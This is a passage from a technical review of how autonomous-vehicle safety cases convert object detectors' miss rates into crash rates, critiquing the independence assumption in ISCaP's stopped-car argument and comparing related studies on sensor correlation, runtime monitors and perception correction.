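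*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) builds this distinction between weak performance and weak evidence into its method. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rainy nights, keeps a separate probability distribution for the detector's reliability in each, and weights the situations by how often they occur. Developers should improve the model if a situation has low recall and plenty of data, and test more before deployment if recall looks adequate but data are scarce.

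They tested this on a camera-based detector and the BDD100K dataset. Across all conditions, the detector found 65.3% of people, based on 24,650 labelled examples. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. Averaging over situations gave the same recall as pooling all the data, but with 21 times the uncertainty on their scale. In ISCaP, splitting the data can change the estimate as well as the uncertainty, because a small change in the miss rate greatly changes the result of the 14-miss formula.

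Herd and colleagues put the foggy scenes in the group that needs more data, which is only partly right because recall there also looks inadequate. If the 22 examples are independent, the upper end of a 95% interval is only 45%, well below the overall recall. Developers can tell from this evidence that the detector is weak in fog, but they need more data to estimate how weak.

A hazard calculation should use the pessimistic end of the recall distribution rather than the expected values that Herd and colleagues report. Their test data contain a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, yet the expected recall is 33% because the method starts from an assumed 50%. With so little evidence, the pessimistic end would be close to zero.

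Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with cautious inputs. Saunders and Burns, in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, studied probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of fires at nuclear plants, where limited data and methods can bias the results upward. They varied the modelling assumptions and measured how the estimated frequency of core damage and the causes contributing to it changed. The change in contributors matters because an overestimated cause can draw money and attention away from one that actually contributes more. This is easy to overlook because a total that is too high seems safe.

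Developers can guard against this by calculating each condition's contribution twice, once with the upper limits and once with the measured rates. Crowded scenes contribute 89% with the upper limits and 0.6% with the measured rates, so developers should label more frames of crowded scenes. If a condition's contribution is large in both calculations, it needs a better detector.

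## What if missed detections come in runs?

All 55 frames of an approach show the same car, usually in the same weather and against the same background. Features that can make the car hard to detect, such as badly reflecting paint or an odd shape like a ladder sticking out of the boot, also stay the same from frame to frame. The formula for the probability of 14 misses nevertheless treats the frames as 55 independent chances to find the car.

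Salay and colleagues concede this in their plans for future work. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect that once the detector misses an atypical car, it will keep missing it. They therefore propose separate linking expressions for typical and atypical cars. For atypical cars, the pattern rate would equal the frame-level miss rate. Deciding which cars are atypical and estimating how common they are is harder. A list of known difficult cars omits any that nobody thought of, and if atypical cars are defined as those the detector keeps missing, the category changes with every retraining.

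Even for ordinary cars, 55 separate chances seems too many. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume as a rule of thumb that frames less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes 31 metres, so by this rule the detector gets about three independent chances to detect the car. The last 10 metres account for 31 of the 55 frames, so missing the car on that one chance would be enough to complete the pattern.

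### Between one approach in 10,000 and one in 14

With independent misses, the limit is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. At the other extreme, the detector misses a car either in every frame or in none. The limit on the pattern rate is then just the weighted miss rate:

0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070

That is one approach in 14, or one crash every 7 km, and it is 700 times the published limit. Both calculations use the same test frames and the same two miss-rate limits.

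The worst case is higher than 0.07, because the same number of misses could spoil more approaches if each bad approach contained exactly 14. In uncrowded scenes, up to 55 × 0.067 / 14 = 26% of approaches could then fit the pattern, and the total for all scenes would be 0.27. This calculation uses Markov's inequality and assumes nothing about how misses follow one another. Without further evidence, a frame-level miss rate therefore cannot support a lower figure.

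Developers would notice a detector that bad on the first day of test driving, so the true figure is presumably much lower. A simple intermediate model assumes that the detector misses a small share *q* of cars in every frame and misses all other cars independently. To keep the average miss rate at its limit *p*, the miss rate for the other cars has to be (p − q)/(1 − q). The pattern rate is then:

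q + (1 − q) × F((p − q)/(1 − q))

Here F is the binomial formula for at least 14 misses in 55 frames. Applying this to both kinds of scene gives:

| Share of cars missed in every frame | Limit per approach | At most one crash per |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 km |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 450 km |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 km |

Once the share of permanently missed cars exceeds about 1 in 1,000, that share, rather than the binomial part, practically determines the result. The published test cannot reveal this share. Permanently missed cars would account for about 15 of the 77 misses in uncrowded frames if the share were 1 in 100, and for one or two if it were 1 in 1,000. A test on single frames cannot distinguish these misses from the others, because it doesn't show whether the detector would have found the car in the next frame.

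### Short runs are enough

Misses can also last for a while and then end, for example while spray partly hides the stopped car. A two-state Markov chain can represent this. In each frame the car is either detected or missed, and the probability of a miss depends only on the state in the previous frame. The long-run share of misses and the average time before the state changes define the chain. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such chains to feed missed detections into simulated driving.

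Let *p* be the share of misses and *a* the probability that another miss follows a miss. The expected number of runs of at least *k* misses in *n* frames is:

p × aᵏ⁻¹ × [1 + (n − k)(1 − a)]

The 1 in the brackets stands for a run already under way in the first frame, and the other term for runs that begin later. Two such long runs in one approach are very rare, so this number is almost the same as the probability of at least one. With *p* at 6.7%, the limit for uncrowded scenes, the results are:

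| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run | 14 or more in a row, of 55 | 24 or more in a row, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 40% | 1.7 frames | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 80% | 5 frames | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The published limit counts all patterns of 14 misses, including scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. If misses are independent, this makes the limit very cautious, because nearly all the patterns counted are harmless, but the margin disappears quickly once misses tend to follow one another. A 40% chance that a miss is followed by another is modest for snapshots a tenth of a second apart, yet it makes unbroken runs of 14 alone as likely as the published limit for all patterns in uncrowded scenes, 1.15 × 10⁻⁵.

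The chain may still underestimate how long unusual cars go undetected, because it gives every missed car the same chance of being found again in each frame, however long the detector has already missed it. A realistic model would probably need to include both cars that are always hard to detect and temporary runs of missed detections.

### Raising the threshold from 14 to 24

In the later simulations by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a crash required at least 24 missed detections within 56 frames. With this threshold and PointPillars' limit for uncrowded scenes, the binomial formula gives a pattern rate of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, down from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. With crowded scenes included, the limit falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per approach, which is one crash in more than 9 billion km.

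For comparison, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from German traffic statistics for 2019 that human drivers cover at least 250 million km per fatality they cause. If the calculation were right, even minor collisions with stopped cars would be almost 40 times rarer than deaths caused by human drivers. The calculation is based on only 1,546 lidar frames, in which the detector missed the car 80 times.

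The formula gives such small numbers because each additional independent miss multiplies the probability by a small factor. But not all real misses are independent. If the detector permanently misses one car in a million, the pattern rate is at least 10⁻⁶, about 30 million times the calculated value for uncrowded scenes. Raising the threshold doesn't help with such a car, because the detector misses it in all 56 frames. A figure like 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ is useful mainly as a sign that independent misses are no longer the main risk.

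The higher threshold is a worthwhile improvement against temporary runs. In the Markov chain with an average run of five frames, it reduces the probability of a dangerous run from 3.4% to 0.3%, a factor of 12. Under the binomial formula, the reduction would be a factor of hundreds of millions. Without any assumption about dependence, the limit falls only from 0.27 to 0.16.

### Testing whole approaches

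Developers can avoid the assumption by treating a whole approach as the unit of testing. They run the detector on every frame of a recorded approach and check whether it misses the car at least 14 times. By the same formula as for crash-free driving, a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes *N* independent approaches without such a failure, where:

N = −ln(0.05) / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000

One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 approaches. If Salay and colleagues had tested 1,546 complete approaches instead of 1,546 frames, and none had contained the pattern, they could have supported a limit of 0.19%, or one approach in about 500. That limit is 19 times weaker than the published one, even though the test would have needed far more data. The published limit is tighter because of the assumption, since single frames contain no information about sequences.

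Thirty thousand approaches of up to 55 frames each make up to 1.65 million frames. Labelling them all by hand would cost €1.3 million to €37 million at the €0.78 to €22.50 per frame that Gottschalk and colleagues assume. Developers could probably label them for much less, because they only need the position of one stationary car. If a human driver stops behind that car, software can work backwards from the final position and mark where the car was in every earlier frame.

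The approaches also have to involve many different cars. Driving 30,000 times towards the same ten cars would give strong evidence about those ten but little about any others. To show at 95% confidence that the detector permanently misses fewer than one car in 1,000, developers need to test it on about 3,000 different cars, drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet, and find none that it permanently misses.

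### How long real errors last

Recent studies contain signs that misses persist from frame to frame, but none measures runs of misses for a stopped car at ten frames a second. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal activity to estimate whether the detector is missing something. They tested it on nuScenes, a public set of 20-second driving scenes with two labelled frames per second. The detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 15% of 6,019 frames.

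The monitor was moderately good at recognising current errors and almost as good at predicting errors 2.5 seconds ahead. It scored 0.69 and 0.67 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If errors were independent and equally likely in every frame, no monitor could have beaten 0.5 except by luck. Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible explanation. Another is that the monitor recognises busy or sparsely scanned scenes, where misses are more likely throughout. Either would undermine a calculation that uses one miss rate for every frame, since 2.5 seconds is as long as 25 frames of the stopped-car approach.

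Errors can last that long in other perception tasks. The system for recognising roadworks in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) started its advisory a median of 39 frames (1.3 seconds) too early or too late. The mean was 81 frames because a few errors were very long. Some of this timing error may come from the labels, since it is often unclear exactly where a work zone begins.

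Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) come closer in *PEM* to what a linking expression needs. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes and fitted a two-state chain for each combination of an object's position and visibility, so the persistence of misses can vary with both. But the labelled frames are half a second apart, so the data skip four of every five frames that a ten-hertz detector would process. The stopped-car calculation would need a chain fitted to labels at the full frame rate.

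The same researchers report the longest interval without a detection as well as the overall detection rate. *Following the Flow* (2026) uses a similar measure for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete images. Unlike recall, this kind of measure distinguishes scattered misses from one long gap.

The length of a detection gap matters even after the car reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead vanish from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in highway-following scenarios, and 27.3% of the trials ended in a collision. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. An attacker who can hide a car from the lidar has reason to hide it in consecutive frames, so missed detections cannot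 be assumed independent under deliberate interference.

### When camera and lidar miss the same car

When a car reflects laser light poorly, adding a second sensor that works differently can help. A camera doesn't depend on laser reflections, and radar needs neither laser light nor daylight. The benefit is greatest if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons, but this again assumes independence.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based and a lidar-based detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. For cars, the results were:

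| | Lidar finds the car | Lidar misses the car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the car | 52.1% | 5.3% |
| Camera misses the car | 19.6% | 23.0% |

The camera missed 42.6% of cars and the lidar missed 28.3%. If these misses were independent, 12.1% of cars would be missed by both sensors, but the actual figure was 23.0%. The camera found 57% of all cars but only 19% of those the lidar missed, which are the ones a second sensor is needed to find.

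These miss rates are high because the data include distant and hidden cars, which are hard for both sensors to detect. Among objects of all types within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent, so distance explains only some of the overlap. The overlap may be smaller for an unobstructed car directly ahead, but Cao and colleagues do not report that case separately. They did not test radar.

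Gottschalk and colleagues show how much such overlap costs. If two systems each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately:

ρp + p²

In the earlier example, a camera and a lidar each miss the obstacle in one approach in 1,000. A correlation of only 0.01 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from one in a million to one in 91,000. The table for cars implies a correlation of 0.49, which would raise the rate to one in 2,000, so adding the second sensor would only halve the risk. The one-in-2,000 figure is illustrative, because failures over a whole approach may be more or less correlated than misses of single objects.

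Developing the networks separately doesn't guarantee low correlation either. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Giving the two networks different training data helped most, while changing their architecture made little difference. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These were small networks on simple tasks, so the exact values are weak evidence about a car's perception system.

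Some shared causes lie outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but leaves the radar unaffected. The assumption fails when a software fault freezes or delays data before the system combines them, or when a calibration fault shifts the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy. This part of the paper gives no rates for these faults, but a frozen data stream produces the kind of long, unbroken error that is practically impossible under the binomial formula.

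Simulations need many runs to show the benefit of redundancy. Piazzoni and colleagues compared lidar alone with camera, lidar and radar combined in three urban scenarios, with 500 runs for each. The vehicle never came within a metre of an obstacle with either set-up. Zero failures in 500 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, so the experiment could not show whether the additional sensors made rare failures less frequent.

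### Estimating the dependence

Developers can check for dependence with far fewer than 30,000 approaches. The simplest test compares the miss rate immediately after a miss with the overall miss rate. If the detector misses 50% of the time after a miss but 5% of the time overall, the binomial formula is wrong for this detector. A few hundred labelled approaches would probably be enough to detect a difference that large.

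They can also count the misses in each approach and see how much the counts vary. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 6.7%, the variance for 55 frames is 55 × 0.067 × 0.933, or about 3.4. If misses in pairs of frames from the same approach have an average correlation of *r*, the variance is 1 + 54*r* times as large, so a correlation of 0.1 would make it 6.4 times as large. This test detects both cars that are always difficult and temporary runs of misses, whereas the first test may not distinguish between them. Repeated approaches to the same car, in different weather and from different directions, would help to separate the two.

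None of these tests directly measures the probability of a very rare sequence. Developers would have to fit a model of dependence to the results and extrapolate, but the models above can have the same average miss rate and still give risks that differ a thousandfold. The safety case should therefore use the most pessimistic model that the data do not rule out. It can also replace the binomial expression with a direct test of whole approaches, as the 2023 template by Czarnecki and Kuwajima allows.

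For redundant sensors, Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest defining a single error pattern over several inputs, such as simultaneous misses by camera and lidar. Developers could then measure how often both systems miss the car during the same approach, instead of estimating each system's failure rate and multiplying the two. They can inject frozen frames and calibration errors to see whether one fault disables both systems, but they would need field data to learn how often such faults occur.

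Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is negligible takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. For a target of one joint failure in a million approaches, both require roughly 3 million approaches.

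## What have other calculations of this kind found?

Other researchers have calculated how often detector errors lead to accidents for a camera-equipped car, an aircraft's runway-sign detector, an emergency braking function and a car driving through intersections. Converted to the same unit, the results for cars range from one crash every 2 km to one every 250 million km. Most of this range comes from different assumptions about the steps between a missed object and a crash, including how successive misses are related, and little of it comes from the quality of the detectors.

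### Perception conditions learned from images

Salvi and colleagues fill in the ISCaP template for the same stopped car, but with YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector for camera images. They use an algorithm to find the perception conditions rather than choosing one in advance. For each image, they record the labelled weather, scene and time of day, and five properties of the image itself: brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether it is blurred or low in contrast. They also record whether the detector missed anything.

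The algorithm groups similar images into clusters, each with a typical example called a prototype. The clusters are fuzzy, which means that an image belongs to each of them to some degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between the image's properties and the prototype's, and σ is the spread of the cluster. An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and an image at distance σ has 0.5. The algorithm takes one image at a time, predicts whether the detector will fail on it, checks the prediction, and adjusts an existing cluster or starts a new one. It can therefore keep learning after developers retrain the detector. The output is a list of rules such as "if the conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is reliable". A safety engineer can look at the prototype image to see which conditions a rule refers to.

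The algorithm formed ten clusters from 6,127 images. It rated the detector reliable in eight of them, including one for snowy city streets by day. The other two contain very dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues exclude both from the operational design domain, which leaves 87% of the 2,626 images they set aside for validation.

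The exclusion lowers the calculated risk by restricting where the vehicle may drive. The restriction would be awkward in practice because it applies only when brightness, contrast and clearness resemble the prototype's, so it could begin and end several times on one street. The vehicle would need a monitor that detects each change and a safe way to respond. The case study assumes that such a monitor exists.

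### Why the result is 2,300 times higher

For the eight remaining clusters, the weighted limit on the miss rate is 0.23. With the exposure and crash rate of the original case study, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about one crash every 2 km, compared with one every 5,000 km for Salay and colleagues.

Most of the difference comes from leaving out the linking expression, which would raise the PointPillars limit by a factor of 700. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from the higher miss rate.

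However, a detector this weak could not support the stopped-car argument even if the linking expression were put back. At a miss rate of 23%, an approach of 55 frames contains almost 13 misses on average, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 40% for at least 14 misses. The formula lowers the risk only when the miss rate is below about 20%.

The 0.23 probably includes many harmless misses. The paper's formula counts only dangerous misses, but its results table describes the 0.23 as the rate of misses in general. In a second experiment with the same detector, dangerous misses occurred in only about 0.5% of the validation images inside the design domain, while misses of any kind occurred in 40% or more. Using 0.5% instead of 0.23 would give about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, 50 times the limit from Salay and colleagues. That figure would be too low, because the 0.5% is a share of all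 images, including those with no car ahead.

The confidence formula in Salvi and colleagues also contains a mistake. It uses (100 + q)/200 as the multiplier, which is 0.995 for a 99% interval. That is the level at which to look up the quantile, and the multiplier should be the quantile itself, 2.58. Code that followed the printed formula would produce margins 2.6 times too narrow, so its 99% interval would really be a 68% interval. The effect on the total would be modest. If the training images were spread evenly over the ten clusters, the margin at a miss rate of 23% would be 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.4.

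The weights matter about as much. Each cluster's weight is its share of all images, so after the exclusion the eight remaining weights appear to add up to less than 1, even though the vehicle now drives only in those eight conditions. If the excluded clusters held 13% of the images, as the validation set suggests, the limit should be 0.27.

### From a safety target to a permitted miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates from the top down. It concerns an aircraft braking aid that uses a camera to find "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the pilots if they approach one. Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they set how rigorous the development process must be, because a program always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network does too, but Pai argues that its inputs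 vary at random, so its errors have a long-run frequency that engineers can limit.

A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs. The permitted rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an average flight is assumed to encounter two signs.

The system has 12 images in which to find a sign. This number follows from the vehicle's dynamics, much like the 14 misses in ISCaP. At its top taxiing speed of 15.43 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If the camera can first see the sign from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers this distance in 1.2 seconds, long enough for 12 images at ten a second.

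The software confirms a sign once the network has found it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore overlooks a sign after seven or more misses. If the misses are independent and each has probability *p*, this happens with probability:

Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, …, 12

The result reaches the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The number of detections needed for confirmation is a design choice. Requiring only five would allow a miss rate of about 17%, and requiring seven would allow about 8%, but requiring fewer detections also lets more false alarms through. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

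Pai adapted the example from Dmitriev and colleagues, who used a Poisson distribution to calculate a permitted miss rate of 19% with five detections. The binomial formula gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ of overlooking a sign at those values, twice the target.

Another of the derived requirements is harder to apply. The network may miss at most 18.7% of the images in a set of 12, which means no more than two misses. This limit is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. A network that misses the permitted 10% of images would exceed the limit at about one sign in nine, even though the software tolerates six misses. The requirement makes sense only as an average over many signs.

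Pai states that the 12 images are not independent, because they show the same sign from successive positions. Pai justifies the binomial formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify on real, correlated image sequences. This is better than assuming independence throughout, but it makes the per-image requirement much less useful. A network that misses 10% of images might miss one sign in ten in all 12 images. It would then meet the 10% requirement but exceed the safety target by a factor of 500.

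Pai calculates that the proposed test size of 26,393 independent images is enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger error. The formula is deliberately conservative and makes no assumption about the distribution; the normal approximation would need about 6,800 images. A test of either size would not show whether misses cluster on particular signs. To verify the target itself at 95% confidence, developers would need about 15,000 encounters with signs without a failure.

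### Assuming the worst about dependence

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), published a year before ISCaP, avoids the problem entirely. It analyses a vehicle that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary obstacles. The vehicle brakes as hard as it can as soon as a single distance estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the perception system has several chances to trigger braking while the vehicle covers the difference between the two.

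A collision requires every estimate in the buffer to fail. The probability that all of them fail cannot exceed the probability that any particular one does, so:

P(collision) ≤ the lowest failure probability of any single frame in the buffer

This holds however strongly the errors depend on one another. In the worst case, all the frames fail together, and the extra frames add no protection. The researchers illustrate the bound with invented figures. If the road has fewer than 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and the chosen frame fails with probability below 0.001, there is less than one collision per 100,000 km.

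They also calculate how much data a stricter target would take. To support a target of one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence, developers could aim to show that the obstacle rate and the failure probability are both below 0.001. If the true values are half that, 15,922 test samples and about 26,500 km of road with counted obstacles would give each test an 80% chance of success. Supporting the same claim from driving records alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

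The saving depends on the rule that one detection is enough. The ISCaP vehicle, by contrast, has to detect the car in at least 42 of 55 frames to stay outside the dangerous pattern, and without an assumption about dependence its limit is 0.27 per approach, which is useless. A vehicle that brakes fully on a single detection also brakes fully for every false alarm. In the 2020 model this is only a nuisance because nobody is driving behind the vehicle, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that it could cause a crash on a real road.

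The bound also requires a much better detector, since a failure probability of 0.001 per frame is about a fiftieth of PointPillars' miss rate. This is somewhat easier to meet because the bound uses the best frame in the buffer, which is probably the one closest to the obstacle. Developers should choose that frame before testing, because picking the lowest of several measured rates would make the result too favourable.

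To prove that a vehicle is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume that errors are independent, which they regard as the most favourable realistic case. If even this gives too many collisions, the design fails. The two bounds can be very far apart. With six frames that each fail 5% of the time, the collision probability per obstacle lies between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 5%. Most realistic targets would fall between these bounds, where the method cannot show whether the vehicle is safe or unsafe.

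In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate a hazard rate for slow, driverless freight trains, building up from single detection channels to three dual-channel modules and a voter. They find the rate acceptable in some settings, assuming that the three modules fail independently. Camera and lidar misses overlap in road data, which is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

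### Overlooked hazards at intersections

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) count an error when the perception system at first overlooks a hazard, such as a car ahead that begins to brake, so they need no step from frames to sequences. Their model puts a car in one of eight states, defined by three features: whether it is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it is above or below 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state. Seven of the 56 possible changes never occurred in the recordings and four occurred between one and four times, so the data cover these changes poorly.

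In the model, when a hazard appears, the car overlooks it with a fixed probability and otherwise notices it after an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state. This delay may lead to an accident. If the probability of overlooking a hazard is 10⁻³, the model gives a 0.1% chance of a serious accident and a 0.12% chance of a minor one in 9,100 hours of driving. At 10⁻⁴, both chances are about a tenth as high. Popov and colleagues consider even 10⁻³ very optimistic for current perception systems.

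Hazards that the detector overlooks cause the most serious accidents during fast driving between intersections, but at low speed they do more harm in intersections. A developer could use this to decide where to improve the detector first.

Popov and colleagues also find that failures of the driving policy, which includes the planner and any safety monitor, matter more than failures of perception. At a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours is 1.2% for serious accidents and just over 2% for minor ones. By their own figures, these chances are 12 and about 17 times as high as in the worst perception experiment, although they describe the difference as two orders of magnitude. The ranking also depends on the chosen inputs, which are hard to compare because policy failure is given as a rate per hour and perception failure as a probability per hazard.

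The low accident figures depend on the assumption that overlooked hazards very rarely cause accidents. Suppose the car meets only ten hazards an hour, which is probably far fewer than in the model. In 9,100 hours it would meet 91,000 hazards and overlook 91 of them, but the chance of any accident is about 0.2%. An overlooked hazard therefore leads to an accident about once in 40,000 cases. The stopped-car calculation uses a crash rate of 1. Popov and colleagues say that such accident rates may be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary several of them to see how much the results change.

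| Study | Direction | Unit of error | Link to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and colleagues | Bottom-up | Missed frame | 14 of 55 frames, independent; every such approach crashes | At most one crash per 5,000 km |
| Salvi and colleagues | Bottom-up | Missed frame | One missed frame counts as a crash | At most one crash per 2 km |
| Pai | Top-down | Missed image | 7 of 12 images, independent only when setting requirements | At most 10% of images missed |
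| Vaicenavicius and colleagues | Bottom-up, invented inputs | Failed distance estimate | All estimates fail, with worst-case dependence | At most one collision per 100,000 km |
| Popov and colleagues | Bottom-up, assumed failure rates | Overlooked hazard | Assumed accident rates after late detection | About one accident per 250 million km, at 60 km/h |

Only the first two rows use a measured detector. The last row shows how much the crash rate after an error can matter. If ISCaP assumed that one in 40,000 errors leads to a crash, instead of every error, its limit would fall from one crash per 5,000 km to one per 200 million km, with the same detector and test data. That substitution would not be valid because the two studies define errors differently, but developers who need a lower limit have a strong reason to measure this rate.

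Simulations with injected errors are one way to estimate how perception errors affect accident risk. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), missed detections and blind regions raised the odds of an accident more than other kinds of error. When errors occurred with a probability of 50%, the odds were 8.53 times the baseline. The risk also depended on how long errors lasted, so a single conversion factor from error rate to accident rate would be unreliable.

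*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses such a factor anyway to estimate how many collisions a year an intersection would have if vehicles shared their sensor data. It starts from an assumed 5.48 collisions with automated vehicles and converts an improvement in a detection score into fewer collisions, using a correlation coefficient and the spread of each quantity. The spread in collisions comes from the Poisson distribution, so it represents chance variation from year to year and is unrelated to the detectors. Such a conversion cannot replace an analysis of which missed detections cause crashes.

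### Monitoring and correcting perception while driving

All these calculations take the detector's output as it is. A runtime monitor could lower the hazard rate by detecting probable errors. If it caught a share *s* of the dangerous error patterns early enough for a safe response, the rate of these patterns would be multiplied by 1 − *s*. The share must count only dangerous errors, because catching harmless ones doesn't change the crash rate.

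Salvi and colleagues use their fuzzy clusters as such a monitor and compare it with four others. Their safety and availability scores translate into these shares:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images rejected without a dangerous miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy clusters | 0% | 3% |

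The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the drive, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can make the vehicle safer without reducing availability. Their results do not support this for dangerous misses, because the monitor caught none. The other monitors did about as well as rejecting images at random. But the validation images contained only about 11 dangerous misses, so a monitor that catches up to 24% of such misses in the long run could still have caught none by chance. The test was too small to establish a value of *s* for any of the five monitors.

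A larger test in aviation had a similar outcome. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses 2,212 images to evaluate monitors for a camera system that helps aircraft land. Without a monitor, the detector made errors on 20.2% of the images. Combining a monitor for conditions outside the design domain with one for unusual images reduced this to 12.7% but lowered availability by 27.5%. If that figure is the share of all images rejected needlessly, the monitors rejected 37% of the faulty images and 34% of the good ones, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random.

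*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) corrects the perception output instead of rejecting it. The system estimates a range of situations that could have produced the current observation, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the car ahead seems to be 20 metres away but could be as close as 15, the vehicle behaves as if that car were 15 metres away. The paper proves that this keeps the vehicle safe if the range always includes the true situation and the controller is safe with perfect perception. In tests on new data, the range included the true situation 91.2% of the time.

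Miao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with an adaptive cruise control that also steers, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Without correction, the vehicle crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain and in none of the nine with clear skies. With correction, it completed 33 of the 45 safely and took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. They attribute the 12 failures to ranges that did not include the true value. The choice of controller evidently mattered too, since the correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third.

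A safety case cannot use 33 out of 45 as the value of *s*, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme weather and gave each scenario equal weight, however rare it is on the road. Even if the correction prevented 73% of dangerous cases in ordinary traffic, the crash rate would fall by a factor of less than four, which is a smaller gain than ISCaP could get from labelling more crowded frames.

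Filtering the output can also make missed detections more common. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines a lidar detector whose less certain detections are removed before they reach the planner. Developers set the certainty threshold on recorded data so that few wrong detections get through, but a threshold chosen in one set of conditions can accept errors in another that a threshold chosen there would reject. A stricter threshold also removes more correct detections, which then become misses for the planner. For ISCaP, developers would therefore have to measure the miss rate after the filter. If a filter removed 3% of PointPillars' correct detections, its miss-rate limit for uncrowded scenes would rise from 6.7% to 9.5%, and the binomial probability of 14 misses in an approach would rise about 40-fold.

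## How much confidence does the top-level number deserve?

The stopped-car calculation gives an upper limit of one crash per 5,000 km. The true rate could be higher if the test frames happened to be easy, if the argument leaves out some kinds of crash, or if one of its assumptions is false. The 99% confidence intervals on the leaf values account only for the chance that the test frames were easy.

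### When several limits must hold at once

The joint confidence of 98% calculated earlier comes from adding up the chances that each limit is wrong, a rule called the union bound. One of those errors, that crowded scenes are rarer than 2.7%, does not matter here because it can only make the total too high. The other three, that either miss rate or the share of crowded scenes is above its limit, should each have a 0.5% chance:

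P(at least one limit is too low) ≤ 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.015

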